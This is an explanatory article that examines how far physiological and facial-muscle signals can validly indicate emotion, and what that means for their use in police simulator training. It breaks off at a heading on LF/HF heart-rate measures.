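# Reading emotion from the face and body: scientific validity and use in police training

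## What an emotion reading claims, and what would make it valid

Affect recognition, or emotion recognition, means inferring a person's emotion or mood from measured signals such as facial movement, heart rhythm or sweating. Researchers and vendors have begun to build it into police training, where officers rehearse difficult encounters in a simulator and then review them with an instructor.

In one such encounter, an officer in a virtual-reality headset stands at the door of a house where a man is in a mental health crisis. Electrodes in the headset's mask record electrical activity in the muscles around the brow and eyes (facial electromyography, or facial EMG). A chest strap times each heartbeat. A wristband measures skin conductance, which is how easily a small current passes across the skin. It rises when the sweat glands become active. In *Psychophysiological insights and user perspectives*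 (Muñoz, Lavoie and Pope, 2024), ten American officers wore the strap and the wristband in a scenario of this kind. *From Multimodal Signals to Adaptive XR Experiences for De-escalation Training* (Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) describes a German prototype whose headset also has the facial electrodes.

Products differ in what they show the trainer. *Enhancing Scenario-Based Training with Real-Time Stress Monitoring* (2025), from the simulator company MILO, describes a display that lines up skin conductance with the scenario video, so the instructor can find the second at which stress rose. The software also gives the officer colour-coded scores: green for well regulated, yellow for needs improvement, and red for flagged.

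### Five steps from the skin to the verdict

A good deal of inference lies between the electrode and the red mark. Nierula and colleagues give a hypothetical case that makes it easy to follow. An officer is trying to calm an agitated virtual citizen. He uses the informal German "du" where politeness calls for "Sie", he speaks loudly, he crosses his arms and shifts his weight back, and his skin conductance response reaches one and a half times its baseline. The system interprets the combination as growing frustration with a risk of escalation. The virtual citizen takes a small step back and looks away, and the trainer later reviews the flagged moment on a timeline. For the skin conductance alone, the argument runs like this:

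1. The sensor produces a signal, here a change in conductance. A loose electrode or a sudden arm movement can produce one too.
2. The signal shows a bodily event: the sweat glands became more active. For the facial electrodes the event would be a muscle contraction, and an electrode over one muscle can pick up its neighbour.
3. The bodily event shows an emotional state, frustration. But people also sweat more when they are startled, exerting themselves or thinking hard.
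4. The emotional state has a meaning in the situation, a risk of escalation. The officer may be frustrated with the headset, or frustrated with the citizen and perfectly patient in what he does.
5. The meaning supports a judgement about the officer, for instance that he controls himself poorly. One bad afternoon may be weak evidence of that.

Each step can fail even when the others hold, and doing one well does not strengthen the next. A hospital-grade heart monitor, for example, would make the first two steps much more secure but would not improve the other three.

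Even in the vendor's own guidance, the later steps are open to interpretation. According to MILO, high stress before a scenario starts is often a healthy sign that the officer is planning, and sometimes a sign of anxiety, uncertainty or perceived threat. Low activation during the scenario may mean that the officer will miss threats, or that the scenario is too dull to provoke a response from anyone. The instructor has to decide which, and the conductance trace is the same in both cases. Nierula and colleagues acknowledge that physiological arousal "cannot be unambiguously mapped to intent or escalation risk". Their prototype passes each data stream separately to a human reviewer and does not yet combine them automatically.

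### Two nervous branches, two dimensions, many emotions

The autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious effort, controls both the heart and the sweat glands. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action by raising heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate (the "fight-or-flight" response). Its parasympathetic branch slows the heart and stimulates digestion ("rest and digest").

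The sympathetic and parasympathetic branches are both active all the time, and either can change without the other, so one measurement cannot place an officer on a scale from calm to alarm. *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* (2025) therefore warns researchers against inferring the state of one branch from a measurement of the other. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* (2023) describes emotions as often involving activation and withdrawal in both branches at once, though sympathetic activity tends to dominate in fear and anger, and parasympathetic activity in relief, contentment and sadness.

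An experiment by Nierula and colleagues shows how this might mislead a trainer. When a virtual character invaded people's personal space, their skin conductance responses grew, but their heart-rate variability did not change. Heart-rate variability is the variation in time between successive heartbeats, which the team uses as an index of parasympathetic activity. When the character looked angry, heart-rate variability changed and skin conductance did not. A trainer who had only the wristband's skin conductance data would have concluded that the angry face had no effect.

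Psychologists describe feelings at more than one level of detail. Arousal is how activated a person is, from calm to highly excited, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Emotion categories such as anger, fear and sadness are more specific, and arousal and valence do not always distinguish them. Fear and anger, for example, are typically both unpleasant and high in arousal. "This officer was afraid" is therefore a stronger claim than "this officer was aroused and disliked it", which is stronger than "this officer was aroused". Evidence that an officer was aroused does not by itself show that the officer was afraid. This matters in training because a frightened officer and an angry one probably need different coaching.

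### What theories of emotion predict

The third step is to infer an emotion from a bodily event. How well we should expect this to work depends partly on what an emotion is, and three families of theory differ on that.

Basic-emotion theories hold that anger, fear and a few other emotions each have a characteristic pattern in the face and body. In older versions, each emotion has a single pattern, and departures from it come from outside the emotion, as when people suppress what they feel, follow social rules about what to show, or feel too little in a laboratory for the pattern to emerge. In newer versions, instances of an emotion vary around a typical pattern that still identifies it. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (2020) calls the assumption shared by both versions the fingerprints hypothesis, because a person's fingerprints also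 smudge and vary from one print to the next but still identify that person.

Appraisal theories start from how a person evaluates an event, such as whether it is new or threatens a goal. In the causal versions, these evaluations produce the bodily changes. Two officers who evaluate the same drawn knife differently should therefore show different bodily changes, and the changes in one officer may differ between two episodes of anger if different evaluations led to them. In practice, according to the 2020 paper, appraisal theorists still often assume a diagnostic pattern for each emotion.

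Constructionist theories predict the most variation. They hold that the brain uses learned concepts to assemble each instance of emotion from bodily sensation, past experience and current goals. On this view, anger while shouting at a suspect and anger while sitting through a reprimand need not share any bodily features, and either may resemble some instance of fear.

If the basic-emotion view is right, a good enough classifier could learn the pattern of fear once and recognize it in other officers, whereas constructionists hold that no set of sensors could do this without a great deal of information about the person and the situation. The dispute is unresolved. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) judged that no bodily measure or combination of measures yet identified any one emotion category reliably and uniquely, though the first author, Lisa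 Feldman Barrett, is also the leading constructionist.

### Reliability, validity and the missing yardstick

The same review sets four conditions for reading an emotion from a face, which also apply, with little change, to measures of heart activity and sweating. Reliability requires that the signal occur in most instances of the emotion. Specificity requires that it seldom occur when the emotion is absent. Generalisability requires that both hold for other people, places and methods. Construct validity requires that the measure capture what it claims to capture. Fear is a "construct" because no instrument can measure it directly, so researchers have to argue from theory and evidence that a given measurement represents it.

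Outside emotion research, reliability more often means that a device gives the same result when nothing has changed. That kind of reliability is useful but easy to mistake for validity. A wristband whose reading rises every time an officer runs upstairs is consistent, but that doesn't make it a better measure of fear. Barrett and colleagues found that studies of facial expression almost never address validity.

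Barrett and colleagues distinguish between measuring a physiological change and interpreting it. A rise in skin conductance can be measured objectively, but someone has to judge what it means emotionally. This somewhat weakens the appeal of physiological measurement, which comes partly from seeming to avoid human judgement. *Ear Thermography as a Candidate Dynamic Index of Sympathetic and Parasympathetic Activity* (2026) expresses the hope that autonomic signals will provide unbiased measures of what people feel, and MILO tells customers that objective scores take the guesswork out of coaching.

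A classifier gets that judgement from its reference labels, which record what a person felt. Developers use three kinds of reference label to train and score these systems.

The most common way to check an emotion reading is self-report, in which the person says or rates what they felt. This is the most direct evidence available of the feeling, but it depends on the person's memory, vocabulary and willingness to tell. Some people have difficulty putting feelings into words, a condition called alexithymia, and a person can be in an emotional state without noticing it. An officer also has reason to choose answers carefully if an instructor will read them.

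A second kind of label comes from the stimulus. The researcher shows people a snake, or threatens them with an electric shock, and records "fear" for all of them, though a shock may just as well irritate someone or make them curious. The brain-recording component of the German prototype relies on this kind of label. Its developers fitted it to the changing distance of an approaching virtual character, so strictly speaking it has learned to track how near the character stood. The developers had to assume, reasonably, that nearness arouses people.

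The third option is to have observers rate the person's behaviour, voice or circumstances. Observers can agree closely and all be wrong, particularly if they share a stereotype of what an angry man looks like.

None of the three detects the feeling directly. Barrett and colleagues point out that this makes validation circular. To test whether a bodily pattern marks fear, researchers must first know when fear is present, and they know that only through another inference. Similarly, a score of 90 per cent against self-reports means only that a system agrees with what people said they felt in nine cases out of ten. How often it is right about what they felt depends on how accurate the self-reports were, and no separate instrument can check that.

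### Why "fear raises heart rate" is not enough

Much of the confidence in emotion readings rests on findings that an emotion produces a signal, for example that fear raises heart rate. Psychologists call this a forward inference. A trainer needs the reverse inference, that a raised heart rate shows fear. The reverse inference can be badly wrong even when the forward one is true, just as very few tall people play professional basketball even though nearly all professional players are tall.

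Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects the two:

P(emotion | signal) = P(signal | emotion) × P(emotion) / P(signal)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the officer is afraid given a raised heart rate, which is what the trainer wants to know. A laboratory study of fear estimates P(signal | emotion), the probability of a raised heart rate given fear. P(emotion) is the prior, or how common fear is in that setting before anyone looks at the sensor. P(signal) is how common a raised heart rate is for any reason.

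An invented example shows how much the last two terms matter. Divide a training session into 100 short stretches and suppose that the officer is afraid in 10 of them. His heart rate is high in 9 of those 10. It is also high in 45 of the other 90, because he is walking, talking or concentrating. Only 9 of the 54 stretches with a high heart rate involve fear. Reading a high heart rate as fear would therefore be wrong five times out of six, even though the laboratory finding that fear raises heart rate holds in nine of the ten stretches when he is afraid.

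A more specific signal or a more frightening scenario would raise this figure. If heart rate were high in only 9 of the 90 stretches without fear, the figure would rise to 50 per cent. With the original signal but fear in half of all stretches, a high heart rate would indicate fear about 64 per cent of the time. But most of the trainer's confidence would then come from knowing the scenario, because even without a sensor the trainer could put the chance of fear at 50 per cent.

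### Helping an officer learn, or grading one

How good a reading has to be depends on its intended use. Formative use is only to help a trainee learn, while evaluative use is to grade, certify, select or discipline an officer.

Heart-rhythm biofeedback is a fairly pure case of formative use. In *Preparing The Heart for Duty* (Michela, van Peer and colleagues, 2025), experienced police officers practised controlling their heart-rate variability during an arousing virtual-reality action game. This kind of training can skip most of the five steps. The officer needs a decent measurement of his heartbeat and a way to see it change, but nobody has to decide whether he was afraid or angry, or draw conclusions about him from that emotion.

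A debrief goes further along the chain, but the officer is there to correct mistakes. If the instructor points to a spike and suggests fear, the officer can clear up the error in a minute by explaining that he had just tripped over a cable. If the same error enters a certification decision, he could lose a post and may never learn which spike was responsible. Nierula and colleagues want trainers to keep responsibility for interpreting the signals, and they ask that feedback be "formative rather than evaluative".

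Good intentions during the debrief are not enough to keep to that, because the data remain available after the debrief. MILO presents its scores as an aid to coaching and officer wellness, but the system also builds individual stress profiles that agencies can follow over time. A supervisor with access to those profiles could use them to choose between two candidates for a specialist unit, which would turn a coaching aid into a selection test without any change to the software.

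## Facial expressions and facial muscle activity

Facial electrodes work well for the first two of the five steps. They can detect contractions too small to see, and Barrett and colleagues rate them as the most sensitive and objective way to measure facial movement. Researchers disagree about the third step, inferring a feeling from the contraction. The evidence is considerably stronger for inferring valence than for inferring named emotions such as anger and fear.

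### Four muscles and how to record them

Emotion researchers who use electrodes mostly record from some or all of four muscles. The last column lists the expressions that basic-emotion theorists say each muscle contributes to.

| Muscle | What it does | Proposed expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Corrugator supercilii, at the inner end of the eyebrow | Pulls the brows down and together | Anger, sadness |
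| Zygomaticus major, in the cheek | Pulls the corners of the mouth up | Happiness |
| Orbicularis oculi, around the eye | Raises the cheek, tightens the eyelids | Happiness, anger |
| Frontalis, in the forehead | Raises the eyebrows | Surprise, fear, sadness |

The muscles that produce facial expressions also have other functions. For example, the orbicularis oculi closes the eye in a blink and narrows it in a squint.

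A muscle contracts when nerves activate its motor units, small groups of fibres that each give off a brief electrical pulse. An electrode on the skin picks up the sum of the pulses beneath it. Laboratories have traditionally stuck electrodes to the face, often with conductive gel, but some newer headsets have dry electrodes in the padding. Gjoreski, Kiprijanovska and colleagues (2022) tested one of these headsets, the emteqPRO mask, in *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device*. The mask has seven electrodes: two on the forehead, two beside the eyes, two on the cheeks and one over the corrugator.

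The raw recording needs cleaning before use because head movements, eye movements and blinks add slow waves, mostly below 20 cycles per second (hertz), and mains electricity adds interference at 50 hertz and its multiples. Gjoreski's team filtered out everything below 30 hertz for the corrugator and below 20 hertz for the eye and cheek muscles, and everything above 500 hertz, where facial muscles produce almost no signal. The lower limits are a compromise, because these muscles also produce some real signal near those frequencies.

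What remains swings above and below zero, so a plain average comes to roughly nothing. One remedy is to rectify the signal, which means turning every negative voltage positive, and then to average it. The other is to square the voltages, average the squares and take the root. For N voltage samples x₁ to x_N:

Mean absolute value = (1/N) × Σ|xᵢ|

Root mean square = √[(1/N) × Σxᵢ²]

Either gives the strength of the activity over a short period. The number is hard to interpret alone because it also depends on the person's skin and anatomy and on the exact position of the electrode. Researchers therefore compare it with another measurement from the same person, most simply a resting baseline. In *Facial mimicry and the mirror neuron system* (2012), twenty people looked at the faces of computer-generated characters, and their corrugator activity rose by an average of 0.50 microvolts (millionths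 of a volt) above baseline for angry faces and fell by 0.31 for happy ones. Activity can fall below baseline because a resting brow is already slightly tense. If an officer frowns over the instructions during the baseline recording, the baseline will be too high and the officer will seem to relax later.

Another method is to scale each reading between the person's own lowest and highest values:

scaled reading = (reading − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

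Mavridou, Balaguer-Ballester and colleagues (2025), in *Affect Recognition in Immersive Room-Scale Environments*, scaled each person's muscle activity to a range that included deliberate, high-intensity smiles, frowns and raised brows. The resulting scores depend on how hard people pose. Suppose two officers' cheek muscles both reach 4 microvolts in an encounter, from a minimum near zero, but one reached 40 microvolts in his posed smile and the other, who made less effort, reached only 20. They score 0.1 and 0.2, so the second officer appears twice as expressive.

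No single processing method has become standard. *The Research* summarises the work of one group that assembled 72 different processing pipelines from choices made in earlier studies.

### Frowning, smiling and valence

*Effects of positive and negative affect on electromyographic activity* (2003), by Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo, is the usual reference on how emotion affects the corrugator, a brow muscle, and the zygomaticus, a cheek muscle. They presented 68 women with series of pictures, sounds and words, recorded activity in both muscles, and asked the women how positive and how negative each item made them feel. As feelings became more pleasant, corrugator activity fell and zygomaticus activity rose. This linear relation was stronger for the corrugator. Positive and negative feelings had opposite effects on the corrugator, but not on the zygomaticus. Lang and colleagues had already found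 in *Looking at pictures* (1993) that activity in the two muscles varied with rated valence, while skin conductance varied with rated arousal.

Later results mostly point the same way, but the relation is modest. *Relationships among Facial Mimicry, Emotional Experience, and Emotion Recognition* (2013) reports correlations with felt valence of −0.26 for the corrugator and 0.28 for the zygomaticus when people watched moving faces. One way to get a sense of these numbers is to take two moments at random and guess that the one with the stronger frown felt worse. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance of being right is

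1/2 + arcsin(|r|)/π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For a correlation of −0.26 that comes to 58 per cent, against 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

Studies of emotional words have had mixed results. In *Bodily Reactions to Emotional Words Referring to Own versus Other People's Emotions* (2017), valence had a clear effect on both muscles, and the effect was larger on the corrugator. In *Perceiving emotions in visual stimuli* (2020), which covered only the first second after a written word appeared, valence had no significant effect on either muscle. The 2020 data only slightly favoured "no effect", so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that a mild, brief stimulus may produce no readable change in the face.

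The headset study by Gjoreski and colleagues is closer to police training, at least in its equipment. Thirty-eight people watched 25 short clips in a virtual cinema and rated their valence and arousal after each one. Corrugator activity fell as valence rose, with a correlation of −0.20. The eye and cheek muscles, by contrast, were least active for neutral clips, somewhat more active for unpleasant ones, and most active for pleasant ones. A moderate reading from the cheek could therefore come from mild pleasure or strong displeasure.

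Muscle activity tracked valence mostly in the pleasant half of the scale. From neutral to very pleasant, the correlation with valence was above 0.6 for the eye muscles and above 0.4 for the cheek muscles. From very unpleasant to neutral, the range that matters more when police respond to a person in crisis, the correlation for the corrugator was only −0.13, which could not be distinguished from chance. Everyone also saw the clips in the same order, with the pleasant ones last, so time spent in the headset may explain part of the pattern. Some of the researchers worked for Emteq, which makes the mask.

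### Do expressions reveal particular emotions?

Basic-emotion theories go further than valence and predict a characteristic expression for each emotion.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They used a scale that earlier researchers, including the basic-emotion theorist Dacher Keltner, helped establish. On this scale, the evidence is strong if the predicted expression occurs in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, moderate at 40 to 69 per cent and weak at 20 to 39 per cent. Anything lower does not support the claim. The evidence for spontaneous expressions in adults from developed countries was weak. Specificity was largely unknown, because most studies did not report how often people made the "angry" face when they were not angry. People asked to pose an emotion matched the predicted faces much better, but this may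 mean only that they knew the stereotype.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the results of the experiments. The complete predicted expression, coded with the Facial Action Coding System (a standard catalogue of visible facial movements), accompanied the emotion in 13% of episodes on average. Including partial expressions raised the figure to 23%. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the expression averaged 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

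In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), the basic-emotion researchers Witkower, Rule and Tracy accept the figures but argue that they show a relatively large association. They point out that it is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology. They also object to the exclusion of some studies, such as those that compared the same person at different moments, and argue that a fuller set would give even larger effects.

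The two sides are partly answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable support for a theory that emotion influences the face, but poor support for diagnosing one person's emotion. The correlation would probably be higher if laboratory emotions were stronger and self-reports more accurate. Barrett wrote in Scientific American that people in urban cultures scowl in about 35 per cent of anger episodes. Suppose that an officer is angry during 20 of 100 short stretches of a scenario and scowls in 7 of them. Even a perfect scowl detector would miss his anger in the other 13. Studies seldom report how often people scowl when they are not angry, so this example assumes that he also scowls in a tenth of the remaining 80 stretches, because he is concentrating or the light is bright. That adds 8 false alarms, which means he is not angry in more than half of the stretches in which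 he scowls.

Keltner's position is less rigid than the one critics often attack. He and Daniel Cordaro wrote in 2017 that no set of muscle actions corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. With other colleagues, he has since proposed more than 20 expressions that combine the face with other channels, such as the voice. On this view, tests of six emotions from the face alone are too narrow. That may well be right, but it doesn't help anyone who has only four facial muscles to judge from.

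Alan Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used machine learning to look for 16 types of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, according to an abstract reproduced by Bownds (2020). Particular expressions tended to occur in particular situations, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and about 70 per cent of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that facial movements vary without much pattern. It also fits the functional view that Nikolic and colleagues (2026) set out, in which expressions came to inform observers because they were consistently linked to inner states. But the videos came without any record of what the people in them felt, so an expression that is common at weddings may reflect either joy or politeness.

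In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo argue that the field has treated three separate questions as one: what makes people produce an expression, how accurately others infer the feeling behind it, and how others respond to its appearance. The use of facial EMG in training depends on the answer to the first question. There is a lot of evidence that people agree about what an angry face looks like, but it bears mainly on the other two.

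### Two tests in simulators

*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) used a camera rather than electrodes, but its setting has a lot in common with scenario training. Thirty-two people sat in a moving simulator while an automated car took a corner and braked for a stop sign, gently or sharply, with or without a pedestrian crossing. They turned a knob throughout to show how comfortable they felt. The researchers then ran facial emotion recognition software on video from the worst case, sharp braking with a pedestrian in front of the car.

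The study had usable data from 24 people. Fifteen showed no detectable facial reaction, although their knob ratings and skin conductance showed clear discomfort. Eight of the nine who did react looked mainly happy, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, perhaps from relief. Fear made up 0.19 per cent of the software's accumulated confidence scores, the least of any emotion. A trainer who relied on the software would have concluded that very few participants felt uncomfortable.

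Some of this was due to the equipment and setup. The room was dark, the webcam sat above eye level, some participants wore bulky eye-tracking glasses, and the software was already known to be weak at detecting fear. Glasses, a lowered gaze and skin tone were among the factors that had made it fail on some of the people excluded from the analysis. But when the researchers reviewed the video themselves, they found no visible reactions that the software had missed. For the most part, participants' faces had stayed still. No one wore electrodes, which might have detected muscle contractions too small to see. The participants also knew that they were in no danger, as does an officer in a simulator. Among those who reacted, only one person showed the same reaction at the same strength when the scene was repeated, which complicates the use of repeated scenarios to measure progress in training.

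The largest test of facial electrodes in virtual reality is the Bournemouth University study by Mavridou and colleagues, carried out at the Science Museum in London. It analysed data from 291 people aged 18 to 35, who wore a mask with seven facial electrodes and saw three versions of a virtual office, designed to be pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. Of these, 139 explored the rooms on foot and 152 sat and watched recordings of them. Both groups rated their valence and arousal continuously with a thumb on the controller.

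Average muscle activity differed between the three rooms at every electrode, and the differences were generally larger in the active group, who were on their feet, than in the seated group. This is useful evidence that facial EMG can work while people are moving. The active group also had higher activity at every electrode in all three rooms. They reported more arousal than the seated group, so some of the increase may have been emotional, but they were also moving, and the design cannot separate the two effects. The analysis compares group averages, which can differ with high significance in 291 people even when the individuals overlap heavily, so it does not show how often the mask would be right about one visitor in one room. *Affective State Recognition in Virtual Reality from Electromyography and Photoplethysmography* (Mavridou, 2021) describes the three-year collaboration with Emteq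 that produced the mask.

### What else moves an officer's face

De-escalation consists largely of talking, and speech moves the lips, cheeks and jaw. The cheek electrodes will pick up this movement whether or not the officer is pleased. Participants in the two headset studies watched clips or explored a room and were not asked to hold a conversation, so those studies provide little evidence of how speech affects the readings. A developer could use the microphone to detect when the officer is speaking and discard the electrode data from those periods. The data from when the officer is listening may still be useful, but much of the encounter would be lost.

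Concentration makes corrugator readings particularly hard to interpret. Gjoreski and colleagues suggest it as one reason the muscle stayed fairly active even during neutral clips. An officer who is trying to remember a procedure, or to hear someone mumbling behind a door, may produce much the same reading as one who is annoyed. Physical effort can tense the face as well. Squinting at a torch beam or a blurry display activates the orbicularis oculi, which also contributes to a happy face.

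The mask's headset also rests on the forehead and cheeks, on or close to the muscles it is supposed to measure, and its pressure changes when the wearer looks down or tightens the strap. Readings vary between people, between days, and even within a day if the electrodes have shifted, so a difference between two sessions may come from the fit. Electrodes can also pick up signals from neighbouring muscles. The corrugator, which lowers the brow, lies just beneath the frontalis, which raises it. Even a small electrode can overlap both, so one meant to detect frowning may respond to raised eyebrows instead.

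The meaning of a smile can be unclear even in a clean recording. A Duchenne smile involves the orbicularis oculi as well as the zygomaticus, and psychologists have long treated it as the sign of real enjoyment. Frank, Ekman and Friesen (1993) called the eye muscle's involvement the best documented marker of an enjoyment smile, and Duchenne smiles occur more often in situations designed to please people. But people can produce them on purpose. Barrett and colleagues cite two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other showed a Duchenne smile, and whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted it better than how happy he said he was. An officer may properly smile to reassure a frightened man, so the smile is poor evidence that the officer is enjoying himself.

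Officers also learn to keep a straight face. A recording that shows little facial muscle activity may come from someone who is calm or someone who is hiding alarm, and hiding a feeling may change it. Davis and colleagues (2009) had 142 people watch positive and negative clips, some while inhibiting their expressions, and found that inhibition weakened some of the emotions. Keeping a straight face may therefore make an officer harder to read and, to some extent, calmer, but the recording cannot show how much of each has happened.

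### From valence to a named emotion

Facial EMG has real but limited support as a measure of valence. Averaged over many moments, stronger corrugator activity goes with less pleasant feelings, and activity in the cheek and eye muscles is highest when people feel good. The evidence is strongest for people sitting still and silent. A reading from a single moment in a conversation is weak evidence of how someone feels, and it is weakest for unpleasant feelings, which most police scenarios involve.

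The evidence for identifying named emotions is much weaker, and part of the problem would remain even if basic-emotion theory were entirely correct. In the standard list of predicted expressions, fear and surprise share raised brows and widened eyes, and surprise adds a dropped jaw, which none of the four muscles produces. Anger and sadness both involve the corrugator, and *Facial mimicry and the mirror neuron system* found no significant difference in corrugator activity between angry and sad faces in its twenty participants. An instructor who sees a burst of brow activity as the door opens therefore has reason to ask the officer about that moment, but not to record it as "anger".

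## Heart rate and heart-rate variability

Officers have much less direct control over their heartbeat than over their facial expressions, which they can learn to keep neutral. The heartbeat is also easier to record than a frown, because its electrical signal is strong enough for a chest strap to detect during considerable movement. Interpreting the recording is harder, because the timing of the beats responds to breathing, talking and standing up as well as to fear. Summary measures of that timing can also be misleading, especially when they cover only a few seconds.

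### Finding the beats

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltage that the heart produces as it contracts. Each beat gives a tall, narrow spike, the R wave, and software measures the interval from one R wave to the next in milliseconds (ms). Heart rate follows from the interval:

beats per minute = 60,000 / interval in ms

An interval of 800 ms between beats corresponds to 75 beats a minute. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues, 2024) recommends sampling the voltage 1,000 times a second, which locates each R wave to within about 1 ms. A chest strap works on the same principle as an ECG but has fewer electrodes. *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context* (Ghazzal, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that good straps agree closely with a full ECG when they fit properly, though sweat and vigorous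 movement can disturb the contact.

Most wrist-worn heart monitors use photoplethysmography (PPG) instead. The sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes as each pulse of blood passes. The pulse has a rounded peak that is harder to time than an R wave. Changes in blood pressure or artery width also alter the pulse's shape and how long it takes to reach the wrist. Stress can narrow the arteries, so some of the variation measured at an officer's wrist may not come from his heart. Movement and strap pressure add further errors, and skin colour can affect sensors that use green light. Quigley and colleagues describe the agreement between optical and ECG measures of variability as modest and recommend the ECG unless practical constraints rule it out.

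### How nerves change the timing

The heart has its own pacemaker, the sinoatrial node, and would keep beating without any input from nerves. Quigley and colleagues give the example of a typical 40-year-old whose heart would beat every 600 ms, or 100 times a minute, without this input. At rest, parasympathetic nerves lengthen the interval by 280 ms and sympathetic nerves shorten it by 35 ms, so the heart beats every 845 ms, or 71 times a minute.

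Suppose the interval then drops to 745 ms. The parasympathetic effect may have weakened by 100 ms, the sympathetic effect may have grown by 100 ms, or both may have changed by less. The heart rate is about 81 beats per minute in every case.

The two branches also act at different speeds. Parasympathetic signals, which reach the heart through the vagus nerve, usually change the current beat or the next one. Sympathetic signals take around 1.7 seconds to have an effect, which then builds slowly, so the heart cannot follow rapid changes in them. Rapid beat-to-beat variation is therefore mostly parasympathetic. Much of it follows breathing, as the heart speeds up when a person breathes in and slows down when they breathe out. Heart rate also rises and falls in a slower cycle of about ten seconds, which accompanies the reflex that steadies blood pressure.

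Heart-rate variability reflects fluctuations in the nerve signals to the heart, not their average strength. The two usually rise and fall together, but when parasympathetic activity is very high, the fluctuations can almost disappear.

### SDNN and RMSSD

The two commonest measures start from the same list of intervals, after software or a researcher has dealt with abnormal beats and recording errors. SDNN is the standard deviation of the normal intervals, or how far they spread around their average. RMSSD is the root mean square of successive differences, or how much each interval differs from the one before. For N intervals x₁ to x_N with mean x̄:

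SDNN = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1)]

RMSSD = √[Σ(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² / (N − 1)]

Five intervals of 800, 810, 790, 805 and 795 ms have a mean of 800 ms, and the squared deviations from it add up to 250. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives an SDNN of about 8 ms. The successive differences are +10, −20, +15 and −10. Their squares add up to 825, which gives an RMSSD of about 14 ms.

If an officer's heart speeds up steadily, with intervals of 900, 850, 800, 750 and 700 ms, the mean is again 800 ms, but SDNN is 79 ms and RMSSD is 50 ms. Each interval is exactly 50 ms shorter than the last, so these values reflect a steady trend rather than fluctuation. Software that treats high variability as a sign of calm would score this officer as much calmer than the first, even though his heart rate is climbing from 67 to 86 beats per minute.

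In longer recordings, this problem mostly affects SDNN. *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* (Shaffer and Ginsberg, 2017) notes that trends have little effect on RMSSD. If the same climb from 67 to 86 beats a minute took five minutes, each interval would be only about half a millisecond shorter than the last, so the trend would add almost nothing to RMSSD. It would still produce an SDNN of about 58 ms by itself. Analysts can subtract the trend first, which would reduce both measures to zero in the five-beat example. But with so few beats, they can't know whether they have removed a trend or part of the variation caused by breathing.

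Both measures are also very sensitive to a missed beat. If the sensor misses the beat between the second and third intervals of the first example, the list becomes 800, 1,600, 805 and 795 ms. RMSSD rises from 14 to about 650 ms, and SDNN from 8 to about 400 ms. Longer recordings reduce the error but do not remove it. Quigley and colleagues warn that one missed R wave in two minutes can increase an estimate of variability several times over.

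### Recording length and very short windows

SDNN tends to grow with the length of the recording, because a longer recording takes in slower waves and more drift. In *Validity of (Ultra-)Short Recordings for Heart Rate Variability Measurements* (Munoz, van Roon and colleagues, 2015), 3,387 Dutch adults lay still and silent while a finger cuff timed their pulse. The researchers calculated both measures from different lengths of the same recordings, with these average results:

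| Length of recording | SDNN (ms) | RMSSD (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (average of three) | 25.9 | 28.2 |
| 30 seconds | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| 2 minutes | 34.0 | 29.2 |
| 4 to 5 minutes | 35.8 | 29.5 |

If a training system compared a two-minute resting baseline with ten-second stretches of a scenario, SDNN would fall by about a quarter on average even if nothing about the officer had changed. RMSSD would barely change, which makes it the better choice for short windows. However, Ghazzal and colleagues report that some smartwatches estimate SDNN fairly well but RMSSD only moderately well.

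Short recordings conventionally last five minutes. *Autonomic Nervous Dysfunction and Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability in Atrial Fibrillation* uses "ultra-short" for recordings of ten seconds to two minutes, so a display that recalculates variability from the last five seconds uses even less data. At 105 beats a minute, five seconds contains about nine beats, or eight intervals. An SDNN from eight intervals would typically be wrong by about a quarter even if they varied at random around a stable average. In fact, the intervals vary with breathing, and five seconds is one whole breath for someone who takes twelve a minute. If the officer breathes more slowly, the window may cover little more than an inhalation, when the heart is speeding up anyway.

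*Long-term association of ultra-short heart rate variability with cardiovascular events* (Orini, van Duijvenboden and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence in favour of such short windows. Among 1,337 people, RMSSD from 15 seconds of ECG correlated at 0.84 with RMSSD from six minutes. In a second group of more than 51,000, RMSSD from five seconds correlated at 0.82 with RMSSD from 15 seconds, and low values still predicted later heart disease. But the five seconds were part of the 15, which raises the correlation, and the participants were at rest. The result also concerns differences between people. A five-second reading can help to sort thousands of people by their usual variability, but it may still be too noisy to show whether one officer's variability changed between the knock and the opening of the door.

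Averaging many short windows makes the estimate steadier. Quigley and colleagues accept windows of ten seconds for RMSSD and 30 seconds for SDNN if researchers combine several from a resting period. But a trainer who does this loses the second-by-second timing that makes the display attractive. Plain heart rate is safer to show over five seconds, because small timing errors largely cancel out in an average.

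### The dispute over LF/HF

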